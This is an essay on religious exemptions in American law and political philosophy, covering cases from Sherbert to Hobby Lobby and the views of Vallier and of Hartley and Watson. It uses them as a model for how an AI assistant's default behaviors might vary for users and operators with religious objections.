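# Religious exemptions as a model for letting AI behavior vary by user

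## What is a religious exemption, and what would its counterpart in AI be?

A religious exemption allows a person, on religious grounds, not to follow a rule that still binds everyone else. As of 2025, 45 American states made exceptions to their vaccination requirements for people with religious objections. Some governments let Jewish and Muslim butchers slaughter animals in ways that animal-cruelty laws would otherwise forbid, and many require employers to relax dress codes for religious clothing. Defenders say that exemptions spare people from acting against their conscience and protect minority faiths, while critics say that they treat citizens unequally and weaken the rule of law.

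AI assistants raise a similar problem. A company chooses one set of default behaviors for users of every faith and of none. Some users will find that the default answers conflict with their convictions and will ask for different ones. Judges and legislators have dealt with similar requests for more than a century, so their practice is a natural place to look for guidance, although an assistant's settings differ from a statute in important ways.

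### Exemptions, accommodations and general options

Suppose a shop requires its staff to take turns working on Saturdays. If the manager excuses a Jewish employee who keeps the Sabbath but still applies the rule to everyone else, that employee has an exemption. Accommodation is a broader term that covers any adjustment made for someone's convictions, including extra services. A hospital kitchen accommodates a patient when it cooks him a kosher dinner. This is not an exemption, because no rule required him to eat the ordinary dinner. A general option is a choice that everyone can make without having to qualify or give a reason. The shop would create one by letting any employee trade a Saturday shift, whether to attend synagogue or a football match.

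The employee who keeps the Sabbath can get Saturday off through a religious exemption or by trading shifts. Under the exemption, her manager has to find out why she wants the day off and decide whether the reason counts. This includes a sincerity test, which checks whether she really holds the conviction she claims. Trading shifts requires no such test, but it works only if a colleague is willing to trade.

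The burden of the Saturday rule is what it does to her, whether she loses pay or acts against her conscience. An exemption may shift some of that burden to third parties, people who are affected by the exemption but did not ask for it. Here they are the colleagues who now work more Saturdays. Whether the exemption harms them or merely withholds a benefit depends on the baseline, the situation with which it is compared. The manager has taken something from them if each had a claim to an equal sharing of Saturdays, but if a fair rota would never have asked anyone to work on a day of worship, they have lost only an advantage they should not have had.

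### How American law came to its present test

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from "prohibiting the free exercise" of religion, and the courts hold the states to the same limit. The modern doctrine on exemptions starts with the Supreme Court's *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963). A South Carolina employer had dismissed a Seventh-day Adventist because she would not work on Saturday, her church's Sabbath. She found no other job that left her Saturdays free, and applied for unemployment benefits. The state turned her down under a law that withheld benefits from anyone who refused suitable work "without good cause". No statute ordered her to work on Saturdays, and the state's highest court concluded that she remained free to worship as she liked. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, disagreed. The state had made her choose between her religion and her benefits,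 and he thought that choice burdened her in the same way a fine for Saturday worship would have. South Carolina's case was also weaker because a state statute already protected textile workers who refused emergency Sunday shifts on grounds of conscience.

After finding a burden, the Court asked whether a compelling state interest justified it. The state warned that people would pretend to observe a Sabbath to collect benefits. The Court saw no proof of such fraud, and added that even with proof, the state would have to show that no other form of regulation could deal with it.

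Justice John Harlan dissented. He wrote that the state had treated her like any other claimant who was unavailable for personal reasons. The majority, he argued, was now requiring the state to pay people who stayed home on Saturdays for religious reasons while it still refused those who stayed home for other reasons. Harlan thought the Constitution allowed South Carolina to make a religious exception but did not require it to.

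Twenty-seven years later, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court came close to Harlan's position in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). A private drug rehabilitation organization had fired Alfred Smith and Galen Black because they took peyote, a hallucinogen, at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon denied them unemployment benefits for misconduct, and its criminal law banned possession of peyote with no exception for worship. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that believers must obey a neutral and generally applicable law even when it forbids what their religion requires. A state may not ban an act only because of its religious motive (his example was a ban on bowing down before a golden calf), but Oregon had banned peyote for everyone.

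Scalia left *Sherbert* in place but confined it to rules, like those on unemployment benefits, under which officials already look into each person's reasons. A flat criminal prohibition leaves no room for that. He feared that a wider test would make each citizen "a law unto himself", a phrase he took from an 1879 decision against a polygamist. Protecting only the practices central to a faith would narrow the test, but he objected that judges would then have to decide which practices are central. He explained away the Court's best-known exemption, for Amish parents who would not send their children to school, as a case that combined religious freedom with a parent's right to direct a child's education. Oregon's legislature remained free to exempt the ceremonial use of peyote, but the Constitution did not require it to.

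Congress responded with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which passed the Senate 97 to 3. The text, now in the United States Code's *Religious Freedom Restoration* (2022), opens with the finding that neutral laws can burden religious exercise "as surely as laws intended to interfere" with it. Under the Act, the objector must first show that the government substantially burdens her exercise of religion, even if the burden comes from a rule that applies to everyone. The government must then show that applying the burden to her furthers a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so. If it fails on either count, she is exempt.

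The phrase "to the person" means that a federal agency has to explain why it needs to enforce the ban against this congregation, and cannot rely on the general importance of drug control. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled against the federal government on that basis in a case about another illegal drug taken in a religious ceremony. The Act no longer applies to the states, because the Court held in 1997 that Congress had no power to impose it on them. State laws therefore fall under *Smith*, except in the more than twenty states that have adopted a similar test of their own.

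The words "substantial" and "compelling" leave open how the two sides of the test relate. Billingham distinguishes two readings in *How Should Claims For Religious Exemptions Be Weighed?* The threshold reading gives every substantial burden the same force, so any compelling interest defeats it. The weighing reading allows a heavier burden to withstand a stronger interest. Billingham prefers the weighing reading and thinks courts follow it in practice. He compares a Sikh whose employer forbids his turban with a Christian who may not wear a cross on a necklace. Both may have a claim, but only the Sikh would be breaking a religious duty, so it should take more to outweigh his claim. Billingham adds that a claim can also be weighty when the practice is central to someone's faith but not a duty.

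American courts are still arguing about when *Smith* applies. Colorado pays for children to attend preschool, on condition that each preschool gives families an equal opportunity to enroll regardless of religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. Catholic preschools asked for an exemption from that condition. They say the state already lets other preschools restrict admission, for instance to "children of color" (question presented in *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). Colorado replies that it allows no exceptions. The justices declined to reconsider *Smith* itself but agreed to decide, among other things, what proves that a rule is not generally applicable (Bomboy, 2026, *Public funding for religious preschools to face First Amendment test*). They heard argument on November 3, 2026, and seemed inclined to side with the preschools (CBS News, *Supreme Court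 seems likely to side with Catholic preschools*).

The argument depended partly on the baseline for comparison. Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked whether giving a Jewish service member Saturdays off is a favor or a way of ensuring equal opportunity (Stanton, 2026, *Brett Kavanaugh asks Trump DOJ lawyer if religious exemptions offer "favor"*). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson told the preschools' lawyer that he seemed to want "a special rule for religious schools". The same free Saturday is a favor compared with the duties of other soldiers, but equal treatment compared with the schedule of a Christian colleague who already has Sundays off.

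### Reasons that justify a rule to everyone

The cases show when American courts will grant an exemption, but they are less informative about why anyone should be owed one. To answer that question, many political philosophers start from the idea of public justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* defines a coercive law as publicly justified if and only if every member of the public has some reason or set of reasons sufficient to endorse it. Those reasons can differ from one member to the next.

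A reason is sufficient when it has some support and nothing defeats it. A defeater is a reason against a rule that is strong enough to leave a person without sufficient reason to endorse it. The claimant in *Sherbert* could agree that a benefit fund needs strict conditions and still believe that God commands rest on Saturday. If the command outweighs the good of the fund by her standards, she has a defeater for the rule, even though most of her neighbors have none.

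Philosophers who accept the principle disagree mainly about whether that defeater counts. Most hold the consensus view, which requires public justification to rest on reasons that people share or can at least assess by common standards. A commandment known only through one church's reading of scripture would have trouble meeting that requirement, either as support for a law or as an objection to one.

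On the convergence view, people may endorse or reject a rule for different reasons, including religious ones. The encyclopedia's example is a trade of apples for bananas, in which each party has a reason to accept and neither needs to share or even know the other's reason.

Many convergence theorists count an objection only if it rests on an intelligible reason, meaning one that others can see is justified by the standards of the person who holds it. An atheist, for example, can follow a rabbi's argument from the Torah to a ban on Saturday work and agree that the rabbi reasons well from his premises, without accepting any of them. Mere dislike does not qualify, because it gives others no reasoning to follow.

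Two other requirements in the literature are stricter than intelligibility. They differ in whether people must share the standards for judging a reason, the reason itself, or both.

| Requirement | Must people share the standards? | Must they share the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | No | No |
| Accessibility | Yes | No |
| Shareability | Yes | Yes |

Almost all of these theorists also idealize. They ask what reasons a person would have with better information and sounder reasoning, so an objection based on a plain factual mistake doesn't count. They disagree about how far to idealize. A believer may have so little in common with a version of herself who knows everything and never errs that she has no reason to care what that version would accept. The philosopher Kevin Vallier defends convergence, intelligible reasons and moderate idealization, and uses them to argue that objectors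 with a defeater should be exempt.

### Defaults, operators and users

An AI system's default behavior is what it does when nobody has instructed it otherwise. For example, an assistant might suggest seeing a doctor to a user who describes chest pain. An operator is a business, school or other body that builds a service on a company's AI model and sets instructions for it, and a user is the person who talks to that service. Companies publish rules on which defaults operators and users may change. Fixed behavior is what the company lets neither of them change, such as a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. An opt-out is any departure from a default by a user or community.

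The legal roles carry over roughly as follows.

| Legal role | In *Sherbert* | With an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | South Carolina | The AI company, or an operator within its own service |
| Rule | No benefits for those who refuse suitable work, Saturdays included | A default or fixed behavior |
| Objector | The Adventist claimant | A user, or a community acting through an operator |
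| Third party | Employers in need of Saturday staff | Anyone else whom the changed answers affect |

The comparison can still hold when the rule-maker is a company. Billingham includes rules made by employers and schools as well as the state, and one of his main cases is Eweida's dispute with British Airways. The airline sent her home without pay because she wore a small silver cross over her uniform, and its code allowed religious jewelry only where the religion required it. British tribunals ruled for the airline, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled for her in 2013. American law also requires private employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless doing so causes hardship. The Supreme Court ruled on that test in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) and has since declined to clarify whether employers must show an actual hardship, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Revisit Groff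 Religious Accommodation Test*.

Other parts of the comparison fit less well. A legal rule usually governs what the objector does, and an exemption lets her act, or refrain from acting, as her faith requires. A default governs what the assistant does, so a user who objects to it is asking for a different service, which makes some opt-outs more like the kosher dinner than the free Saturday. Philosophers also usually apply the public justification principle to coercive laws, and an AI company cannot fine or imprison anyone. A few extend the principle further. Gerald Gaus and Chad Van Schoelandt apply it to the moral demands that people make of one another, and Colin Bird applies it to laws that coerce nobody but affect citizens' standing. Finally, a court is separate from the legislature whose rule it reviews, whereas a company that heard objections to its defaults would be judging its own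 rule unless it appointed someone else to do so.

If any user can change a default by asking, nobody needs an exemption from it. The counterpart of a religious exemption exists only when the company applies a behavior to most users but exempts some because of who they are or what they believe. The company would have to stop treating a behavior as fixed before it could exempt anyone from it. A default that operators may already change for commercial reasons looks more like the benefit rule in *Sherbert*, which allowed exceptions for "good cause", than like Oregon's drug law.

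### Four requests

Four invented requests illustrate these roles. In the finance request, a Muslim user asks how to pay for a car and later for a house. By default, the assistant compares the usual products, most of which charge interest. He understands Islamic law to forbid paying interest, so he wants advice that leaves out interest-bearing loans. He may end up with a more expensive contract or keep renting for a few more years, and a spouse who shares the household budget would bear part of that cost.

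In the medical case, a Jehovah's Witness is preparing for an operation in which he could lose a lot of blood. By default, the assistant recommends transfusion where standard medical guidance does. The man's faith forbids him to accept blood, so he asks the assistant to stop recommending transfusion and discuss only the alternatives. He is an adult, and the danger is to his own life. Some months later, his young child needs surgery and he makes nearly the same request, but the patient is now a third party who may be too young to hold the belief.

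In the school request, a religious school has built a tutoring service on a company's model, which makes the school an operator. It instructs the assistant not to discuss evolution or sexuality with pupils. The assistant could comply by telling a pupil that the subject is off limits and sending her to a teacher, or by answering her biology question as though the theory of evolution did not exist. The school objects to the default, and perhaps the parents do too, but the pupils, who are the users, have not asked for a change.

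In the condemnation request, a user asks for tracts attacking a named group and explains that his religion obliges him to denounce the group's members. By default, the assistant refuses this request from anyone. The objectors in the finance, medical and school requests want the assistant to leave something out, whereas this user wants it to write something it would write for nobody else. The people he wants to denounce take no part in the conversation. He can still write the tracts himself, so it is debatable whether the refusal burdens his religion, as the loss of benefits did in *Sherbert*, or only withholds a service he had no claim to.

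## How does Vallier argue that objectors should be exempt?

Kevin Vallier set out his version of the convergence view in a book, *Liberal Politics and Public Faith* (2014), and returned to exemptions in an article, *The Moral Basis of Religious Exemptions* (2016). He starts from coercion and brings in religion later, as one source of people's reasons for objecting to being coerced. His argument has five steps.

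1. A state may coerce people through a law only if each of them has sufficient reason to endorse that law.
2. Any intelligible reason can count for or against a law, including a religious one.
3. An intelligible religious reason can therefore be a defeater for the person who holds it.
4. The state may not enforce a law against someone who has a defeater for it.
5. It must therefore repeal the law, change it or exempt the objector.

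In *Consensus, Convergence, Restraint, and Religion*, a review of the 2014 book, Billingham expects this approach to lead to "many more legal exemptions" than the consensus view would.

### The burden of proof

Vallier's argument depends on a presumption against coercion, which liberals have defended since at least John Stuart Mill. Anyone who proposes to force other people to do something has to justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's version: "liberty should be the norm, coercion always needs some special justification." The government therefore has to show that an objector has sufficient reason to accept the law. She doesn't have to show that her religion is true or that society would gain by excusing her.

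The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who opposes most exemptions, rejects this asymmetry. When asked why the general welfare should override an individual's conscience, he answers that one might as well ask why her conscience should override the general welfare. Swan, in *How Should We Treat Religion?*, replies that the two questions are equivalent only for someone who has already given up the presumption. Without it, a person would need society's permission to act on her own ends. Swan also doubts that "the general welfare" is neutral, since conscientious objectors to a law usually dispute whether it makes them better off.

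The presumption does not quite settle what a state should do about a law that it can't justify to everyone. As the encyclopedia points out, a government could treat unjustified coercion as an evil to minimize. It might then force ten objectors to comply if that spared a hundred other people from something worse. Vallier's conclusion requires a stricter principle, under which the state may not coerce the ten even to spare the hundred. He seems to accept this principle, since he writes in *The Contraception Mandate Part II*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, that a liberal state commits an injustice when it demands compliance with a law that violates someone's conscience.

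### Which objections count

Vallier defends admitting religious reasons on two grounds. The first is integrity. People have an interest in living by their deepest beliefs and projects, and a law that ignores those beliefs can force them to choose between obeying it and staying true to themselves. The second is that people who reason well still disagree, about standards of evidence as much as about conclusions, so holding everyone to one standard would favor those who already accept it. He presents both as values that every defender of public justification shares. Billingham has some sympathy with the convergence view but doubts this part of the case for it, because a consensus theorist can say that she too respects disagreement, by basing laws on reasons that everyone can accept.

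Vallier's moderate idealization corrects only gross errors. A woman who refuses a vaccine because she wrongly thinks it contains pork has no defeater for the rule that requires it. If she refuses because she believes that God forbids vaccination, learning the ingredients would not remove her objection, and she may well have a defeater.

Replying to a commenter, Vallier also separates objections of conscience from ordinary moral complaints. He restates the commenter's criticism as a dilemma. If everyone's moral objections can defeat laws, few laws survive and the principle is libertarian rather than liberal. If only religious objections can, the principle treats secular citizens as less than equal.

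Vallier answered that people often have sufficient reason to endorse a law they consider second-rate. If everyone wants some kind of safety net but people disagree about which of three designs is best, all three are eligible, and a vote can decide among them. A far more generous scheme might be ineligible because libertarians have defeaters for it, and a very meager one might be ineligible because social democrats do. Citizens have to accept a law they merely find less than fully just, but not one that forces them to do something they believe is seriously wrong. Vallier applies this to religious and secular conscience alike.

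The distinction is harder to apply when the objector's part in the wrong is indirect. A pacifist whose taxes pay for weapons could say that she lives under a bad policy, which would be a complaint, or that the state makes her finance killing, which sounds like conscience. Vallier can't reject her claim just because it concerns taxation, since he says that conscience can defeat redistribution too. He would have to decide how close to an act a person must be to count as taking part in it. His best-known example raises the same difficulty.

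### The contraception mandate

In 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services used the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 reform of American health insurance, to require that employers' health plans cover contraception. The rule applied to employers that chose to offer insurance, and 28 states already had similar policies, according to Maggie Garrett of Americans United for Separation of Church and State, writing in Cato Unbound's *Religious Freedom* (2014). The rule fully exempted houses of worship. After other religious institutions protested, the Obama administration let religious nonprofits opt out by signing a form, and their insurers had to provide the coverage instead. The administration did not offer this arrangement to religious owners of businesses. In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled for some of them in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, which applied the Religious Freedom Restoration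 Act to closely held companies.

The Catholic Church regards most uses of contraception as gravely immoral. The Little Sisters of the Poor, an order of nuns that runs homes for the elderly, objected even to signing the form, because they believed that doing so would authorize someone else to provide what they considered sinful. They faced heavy fines if they neither signed nor provided the coverage.

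Vallier defended the objectors in *A Genuinely Liberal Approach to Religion in Politics*, which opened the same Cato Unbound exchange in October 2014. He wrote that religious organizations had given sincere and well-reasoned arguments against the mandate, drawing on hundreds of years of thought. If reasons like theirs can be defeaters, then many religious citizens can defeat any justification for the mandate, "at least as it applies to them". A secular reader can follow the reasoning from Catholic premises to a refusal to pay. The state also requires Catholic employers to act, which goes further than adopting a policy that Catholics dislike.

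Garrett's main complaint was that exemptions harm employees, but she also saw little burden on the employers. She argued that insurance is like a paycheck, which employees may spend on contraception without making the employer responsible. Vallier replied that the comparison should be judged from the employers' point of view. If the government made a religious business pay directly for abortions, he said, it would not be enough to reply that abortion is in fact permissible, because the owners sincerely and reasonably believe otherwise. Garrett also wondered why the nuns objected so strongly to signing a form. Vallier thought the government should instead have to explain why it needed their signature, since it had other ways to get contraception to women, such as subsidizing it directly.

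That reply is convincing about who has to give reasons, but it may accept too much of the objector's description of her situation. Garrett pointed out that the law obliged the insurer to provide the coverage whether or not the nuns signed the form, which only notified the insurer. If she was right about the law, moderate idealization would correct the nuns' belief that their signature authorized anything. They could still hold that signing made them complicit, since complicity is a moral question that Catholic theology addresses at length. Vallier's test thus protects their judgment about what counts as sin, but not a mistaken belief about what the form did.

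Vallier thought exemptions for employers should cover churches, religious nonprofits and closely held businesses, but not publicly held companies, which he thought "arguably have no conscience to be violated". He admitted that exemptions could become a problem if too many people used them. If every baker in a region refused to make cakes for same-sex weddings, for example, the couples might suffer a real stigma. He did not expect that to happen, because so few people were asking for such exemptions.

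### Why religion can block a law but seldom justify one

Vallier argues that a religious conviction can defeat a law far more easily than it can justify one. A law is justified only if every citizen has a sufficient reason for it, and a reason drawn from one faith will usually be sufficient only for people of that faith. An objector, however, needs only a reason of her own to defeat the law. Vallier therefore writes that religion belongs in politics "primarily as defense, rather than offense". Believers can still endorse laws on religious grounds, as long as other citizens have sufficient reasons of their own. Secular doctrines also cannot justify coercing people who reasonably reject them.

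Vallier's other example in the essay is same-sex marriage. He supposes that conservatives have successful, though not indubitable, arguments that marriage can only be between a man and a woman. Those arguments still would not justify writing that definition into law, because many people can reasonably reject them. A law that recognizes same-sex marriage and requires religious organizations to give benefits to the couples is also unjustified, because the organizations can reasonably reject it. Vallier would prefer the government to get out of marriage altogether, but as a second best he accepts legal recognition with extensive religious exemptions.

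The political theorist Patrick Deneen objected that believers do not divide their faith into defense and offense, because they defend the Church so that it can convert all peoples. Vallier answered that conflicts of conscience mostly arise when people are forced to act, and rarely when they are told not to force others. A Quaker drafted into the army has to do what his faith forbids, which isn't true of a Quaker who loses a vote to outlaw war toys. Vallier allowed two exceptions. Opponents of abortion believe they are protecting people from murder, and he thinks they may press for restrictions as ordinary citizens. Some Muslims believe they must apply religious law to non-Muslims, and he accepts that his view would bind their consciences, but he rejects the demand as illiberal.

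Billingham calls the convergence view "something of a double-edged sword" for religious citizens, because it protects them from some laws they object to but also lets their neighbors' defeaters block laws they want. Suppose a church wants a law closing shops on Sundays. On the consensus view, the law might pass, since workers' need for rest is a reason everyone can recognize. On the convergence view, one shopkeeper with a strong enough reason against the law could defeat it, even if nobody else shares that reason.

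### A worked example

The test could apply to a village of 100 adults who share an irrigation canal that silts up unless people clear it. A proposed law would make every adult take turns at the work, on whatever day the turn falls. Ten keep the Sabbath and believe that God forbids them to work on Saturday. The village can pass the law as proposed, pass it but exempt the ten from Saturday turns, or pass no law and let the canal silt up.

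Ninety villagers rank the law first, the law with an exemption second and no law last. They would rather everyone shared the Saturday work, but they would work a few more Saturdays themselves to keep the water flowing. The ten objectors rank the law with an exemption first, no law second and the law without an exemption last. They want the water as much as anyone, but would go without it rather than break the Sabbath.

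Vallier compares each law with having no law because of the presumption against coercion. If the village does nothing, it forces nobody and has nothing to justify. A law is justified only if each person ranks it above having no law. The proposed law fails this test because ten people rank it lower. The law with an exemption meets it for all 100. Ninety of them would have preferred the law without the exemption, but they are in the same position as the citizen who gets her second-choice safety net.

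The ten are entitled to an exemption only because they rank the law without one below no law at all. If their religion merely encouraged rest on Saturday, and they preferred an exemption but still ranked the law without one above no law, that preference would not entitle them to it. The law would then be eligible with or without the exemption, and the village could choose between the two versions by a vote that the ten would lose.

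Now suppose the village gives all the Saturday turns of the ten to the five neighbors who live closest to the canal. These five are among the original ninety and still rank the law first. But they would rather let the canal silt up than clear it nearly every Saturday, so they rank having no law second and the law with an exemption last.

| Option | People who rank it above no law at first | When five neighbors bear the cost |
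|---|---|---|
| The law | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| The law with an exemption | 100 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

Neither version of the law now passes, so the village has no law. This is odd, since all 100 people prefer some version of the law to none. A vote would avoid this outcome, because 95 people prefer the law with the exemption to no law, but the principle requires that everyone have sufficient reason to accept a law.

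The village can solve this problem if it is able to change the law again. It could spread the extra Saturdays over all ninety, or have the ten make up their missed turns on Sundays, and everyone might prefer either version to having no law. In response to the worry that too many rules would be defeated, the philosopher Gerald Gaus similarly argues that people usually have strong reason to prefer an imperfect rule to none.

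The five have a say here because the amended law still coerces them into clearing the canal, and more often than before. In Vallier's view, an employer who drops contraception coverage does not coerce its employees, because it is only refusing to pay for something. His critics dispute whether that difference should matter so much. The ranking test also does not measure how much anyone loses. If the extra Saturdays were only a nuisance to the five, and they still ranked the exemption just above no law, the exemption would pass even if it divided the work unfairly.

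### Exempt the objectors or repeal the law?

If ten people lack sufficient reason to endorse a law, the public justification principle, read literally, makes the law unjustified, and the obvious remedy is to repeal it for everyone rather than exempt the ten. In *Why Liberals Must Oppose the Contraception Mandate*, an earlier post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Vallier condemned the mandate outright as illiberal and authoritarian. His later phrase "at least as it applies to them" leaves room for a mandate that binds other employers. The reviewer for Public Discourse, a conservative online journal, takes him to mean that the state must repeal or reform an unjustified law. Swan, who adopts Vallier's standard of intelligible reasons, says that the state should repeal it or exempt the objectors.

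The case for exempting objectors depends on what the state has to justify. If it must justify each application of a law to each person, exempting the objectors removes only the applications it can't justify. But repeated exemptions can undo a law. The five neighbors could claim an exemption from their extra turns, the village would pass those turns to five other people, and they might object too. If the state has to justify the law as a whole, adding an exemption amends the law, and the amended law must pass the same test as any other. Gaus takes a position between these. He wants rules specific enough to settle which conduct they permit, but general enough to govern whole classes of conduct. A Saturday exemption for Sabbath-keepers could meet that standard, but a separate rule for each villager could not.

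Treating the exemption as an amended law also gives the best argument for exempting objectors rather than repealing the law. In the first version of the canal example, all 100 villagers prefer the amended law to no law. If the law were repealed, ninety people would lose their water and the other ten would be worse off than with the exemption.

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that exemptions rarely survive a dilemma, which Patten (2016) discusses in *Religious Exemptions and Fairness*. If the case for a law is strong enough, the state should enforce it on everyone, and otherwise it should repeal the law. Vallier's rankings offer a way to escape this dilemma. The case for clearing the canal is strong enough for ninety people but too weak for ten, and the canal stays open without the ten's help on Saturdays. The dilemma still applies where a law fails unless everyone obeys, such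 as a ban on campfires in a dry forest, which a single exempt camper could burn down.

The contraception mandate is a harder case for Vallier than the canal, because some objectors may want the law repealed rather than an exemption from it. In First Things' *Covering Contraception Protecting Conscience* (2011), a critic of the mandate argued that if contraception and abortion are immoral, the rule can only harm the common good. Someone who believes that would rank having no mandate above having one that exempts Catholics, because every other employer would still have to pay for what she considers a grave wrong. If her ranking counts, the state has to repeal the mandate rather than add an exemption.

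Vallier can answer by distinguishing conscience from complaint. The employer's objection to paying is a matter of conscience, because the law makes her pay. Her objection to other employers paying is a moral complaint about a law that leaves her free, and it is not a defeater. This distinction allows her to be exempted without the law being repealed, but it disregards what may be the larger part of her objection. The canal example avoids the problem because Sabbath-keepers do not usually mind if their neighbors work on Saturdays.

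Bespalov (2019), in *Negotiating Religious Exemptions*, rejects exemptions even assuming that religious arguments may play a part in public justification, because he thinks exemptions arbitrarily bend the people's sovereign will to religious doctrine. The exemption doesn't seem arbitrary in the canal case, where ninety villagers accept it for the sake of their own water and need no view about the Sabbath. But the ninety would still have voted for the law without the exemption, and the principle would have overruled them. Vallier would defend that, since he holds that a law has no authority over people who have conclusive reason to reject it. Bespalov gives the authority to citizens as equal lawmakers, so he and Vallier disagree about the power of majorities, and they would still disagree if no objection were religious.

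Vallier does not always favor an exemption. He would rather abolish government marriage than exempt people from recognizing it, and his alternatives to the contraception mandate included price subsidies and a health system that did not rely on employers. Garrett replied that these were new government programs rather than exemptions, and had no chance of passing. She had a point about the politics. Vallier's argument forbids the state to enforce the law against the objectors. An exemption is often the easiest way to comply, but the argument does not require one.

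### The objection from truth

Some of Vallier's critics want exemptions but think he has given the wrong reason for them. The Public Discourse reviewer, who admires the book, argues that "it is true claims about the good of religion that justify accommodation". On this view, the state should exempt the Little Sisters because religion really is good for people and the mandate interferes with it. It would not be enough that the nuns' objection makes sense from their own standpoint, since many things that make sense from people's own standpoints do them no good. The First Things critic doubts that neutral ground exists. He argues that whether a contraception mandate serves the common good depends on whether contraception is wrong.

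Swan argues that in the Amish school case, a neutral state may not give Amish beliefs extra weight on the grounds that they might be true, just as it may not dismiss them as silly. That extra weight could change the decision. The benefits of the two years of high school that Wisconsin required might outweigh the good of letting the parents follow their conscience, but not that good combined with the further good of living as God wishes, if there is a God who wishes it.

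Vallier can reply by asking who would judge the truth. Leiter also thinks the standing of religious belief should affect exemptions, and he concludes that believers hold their faith "culpably without epistemic warrant". He would treat their claims more favorably if a certain kind of Thomism were correct and reason required belief in God, but he thinks reason doesn't require it. Officials who shared his opinion and applied the reviewer's principle would refuse the Little Sisters an exemption. Exemptions are most useful to people whose beliefs the majority rejects, and a test of truth is least likely to protect those people. An article in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, similarly argues that persuading the majority that contraception is wrong has nothing to do with protecting the religious liberty of people whose beliefs are at odds with the majority's.

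Vallier lets ordinary citizens argue from scripture as much as they like, but he follows Rawls in denying that being right gives a person political authority over others. The reviewer reports that Vallier thought the truth objection got all its force from concern for integrity, and so thought he had answered it by letting religious citizens speak and vote as they believe. The reviewer is right that this is too quick. Someone who is free to say what she believes can still think the state ought to act on it because it is true.

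The reviewer's stronger example is abortion. Some citizens have defeaters for laws that restrict it, since they do not believe that a fetus is a person. But if a fetus is a person, it also belongs to the public to whom the state owes a justification, and it would have a defeater for laws that put its life at risk. Vallier concedes in a footnote that the question of personhood would have to be settled. Counting defeaters cannot settle it, because the count depends on who is a member of the public, so here he needs to know the truth about personhood, as his critic says. The concession does not affect most exemptions, because nobody doubts that the Little Sisters or the Sabbath-keepers by the canal are members of the public.

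The public justification principle raises a similar question, since not everyone accepts it. If the state must justify its rules to each person by her own standards, it may seem that it must justify this principle too, and a believer who thinks rulers should enforce God's law has reason to reject it. Some defenders argue that the principle passes its own test. Swan suggests that it doesn't have to, because it is not a coercive rule and he cannot see whom it is supposed to coerce. His answer works well when the principle excuses nuns from signing a form, but less well when someone loses the protection of a law because a neighbor had a defeater for it.

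## Do the reasons for an exemption have to be shared, or religious?

Vallier would excuse the Little Sisters from the contraception mandate for a reason that most Americans do not accept. In *Integrity and the Case for Restraint*, the philosophers Christie Hartley and Lori Watson argue that a state may not grant an exemption on such grounds. They hold a strict version of the consensus view, under which an exemption, like a law, needs a justification that all citizens can share. They would still exempt some believers, but only on grounds that nonbelievers can invoke too. This raises a second question, whether a religious objector has any better claim to an exemption than a secular one.

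### An exemption as part of the law

Hartley and Watson start from the philosopher John Rawls's theory of political liberalism. Rawls thought that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and how to live, so they should use political power only on grounds that other citizens could reasonably accept. On Hartley and Watson's reading, at least the most fundamental laws must rest on values that people hold as free and equal citizens. Judges, legislators and ordinary citizens must set their other convictions aside when they decide, vote or argue about such laws.

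Hartley and Watson extend this requirement to exemptions because an exemption is part of the law that contains it. Even if we treat the exemption separately, it is still law, backed by the state's power. In the canal village, for example, excusing ten people from Saturday turns gives the other ninety more Saturdays to work. The ninety can ask why, and Hartley and Watson would not let the village answer that God commands the ten to rest, because the ninety do not believe it.

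Vallier could accept most of this. He too would ask whether the amended law is justified to all 100 villagers, but he thinks it is enough that the ninety want the water. He believes the state owes a justification to each person it coerces, whereas Hartley and Watson think citizens owe it to one another, because a law gets its authority from their agreement on terms suited to free and equal people. By that standard, the ninety still lack a proper justification for their neighbors' Saturdays off, even if they are content with the result.

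When an exemption places no burden on other people, a convergence theorist can also reply that it does not seem to coerce anyone. *Why Tolerate Conscience?* (Boucher and Laborde, 2014) mentions that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police lets Sikh officers wear a turban with the uniform. No other officer has to do anything more as a result. But an officer who would like to wear a baseball cap could still ask why the police refuse him the same freedom. Hartley and Watson can explain this complaint about unequal treatment more easily than a theory concerned only with coercion can.

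### Does the requirement violate believers' integrity?

The usual objection to such a requirement is that it violates religious citizens' integrity by making them suppress their deepest commitments whenever they take part in politics. Vallier writes in *True Liberalism Protects Authentic Religious Commitment and Personal Integrity* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that this objection motivates his criticism of mainstream political liberalism. He says it would be "a severe defect" if liberalism required such violations.

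Hartley and Watson reply that integrity alone can't justify an exemption. They draw on several accounts of integrity from the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun. A person might have integrity because her desires form a consistent whole, because she stays true to the projects that make her who she is, or because she refuses to cooperate with what she considers evil. On any of these accounts, she can have integrity whatever her values are. A mobster who kills his wife when he learns that she secretly belongs to another group may be as true to himself as a human rights activist is, but no liberal thinks the state should accommodate him. Some other standard has to separate the two, and Hartley and Watson use reasonableness, which includes a willingness to cooperate with others on fair terms.

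A reasonable believer might still complain that the law makes her cooperate with evil. Hartley and Watson answer with Rawls's example of Catholics who oppose a legal right to abortion. These Catholics can argue against the right, and if they lose, they can accept it as legitimate law without approving of abortion or ever having one. Calhoun prefers to think of integrity as standing up for one's best judgment before other people. Hartley and Watson say that believers remain free to do that in churches, newspapers and protests, but that this differs from claiming their judgment justifies coercing people who reasonably reject it. They compare the citizen to a pharmacist who fills a valid prescription for a drug he disapproves of. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist can leave his profession but most people cannot realistically leave their society.

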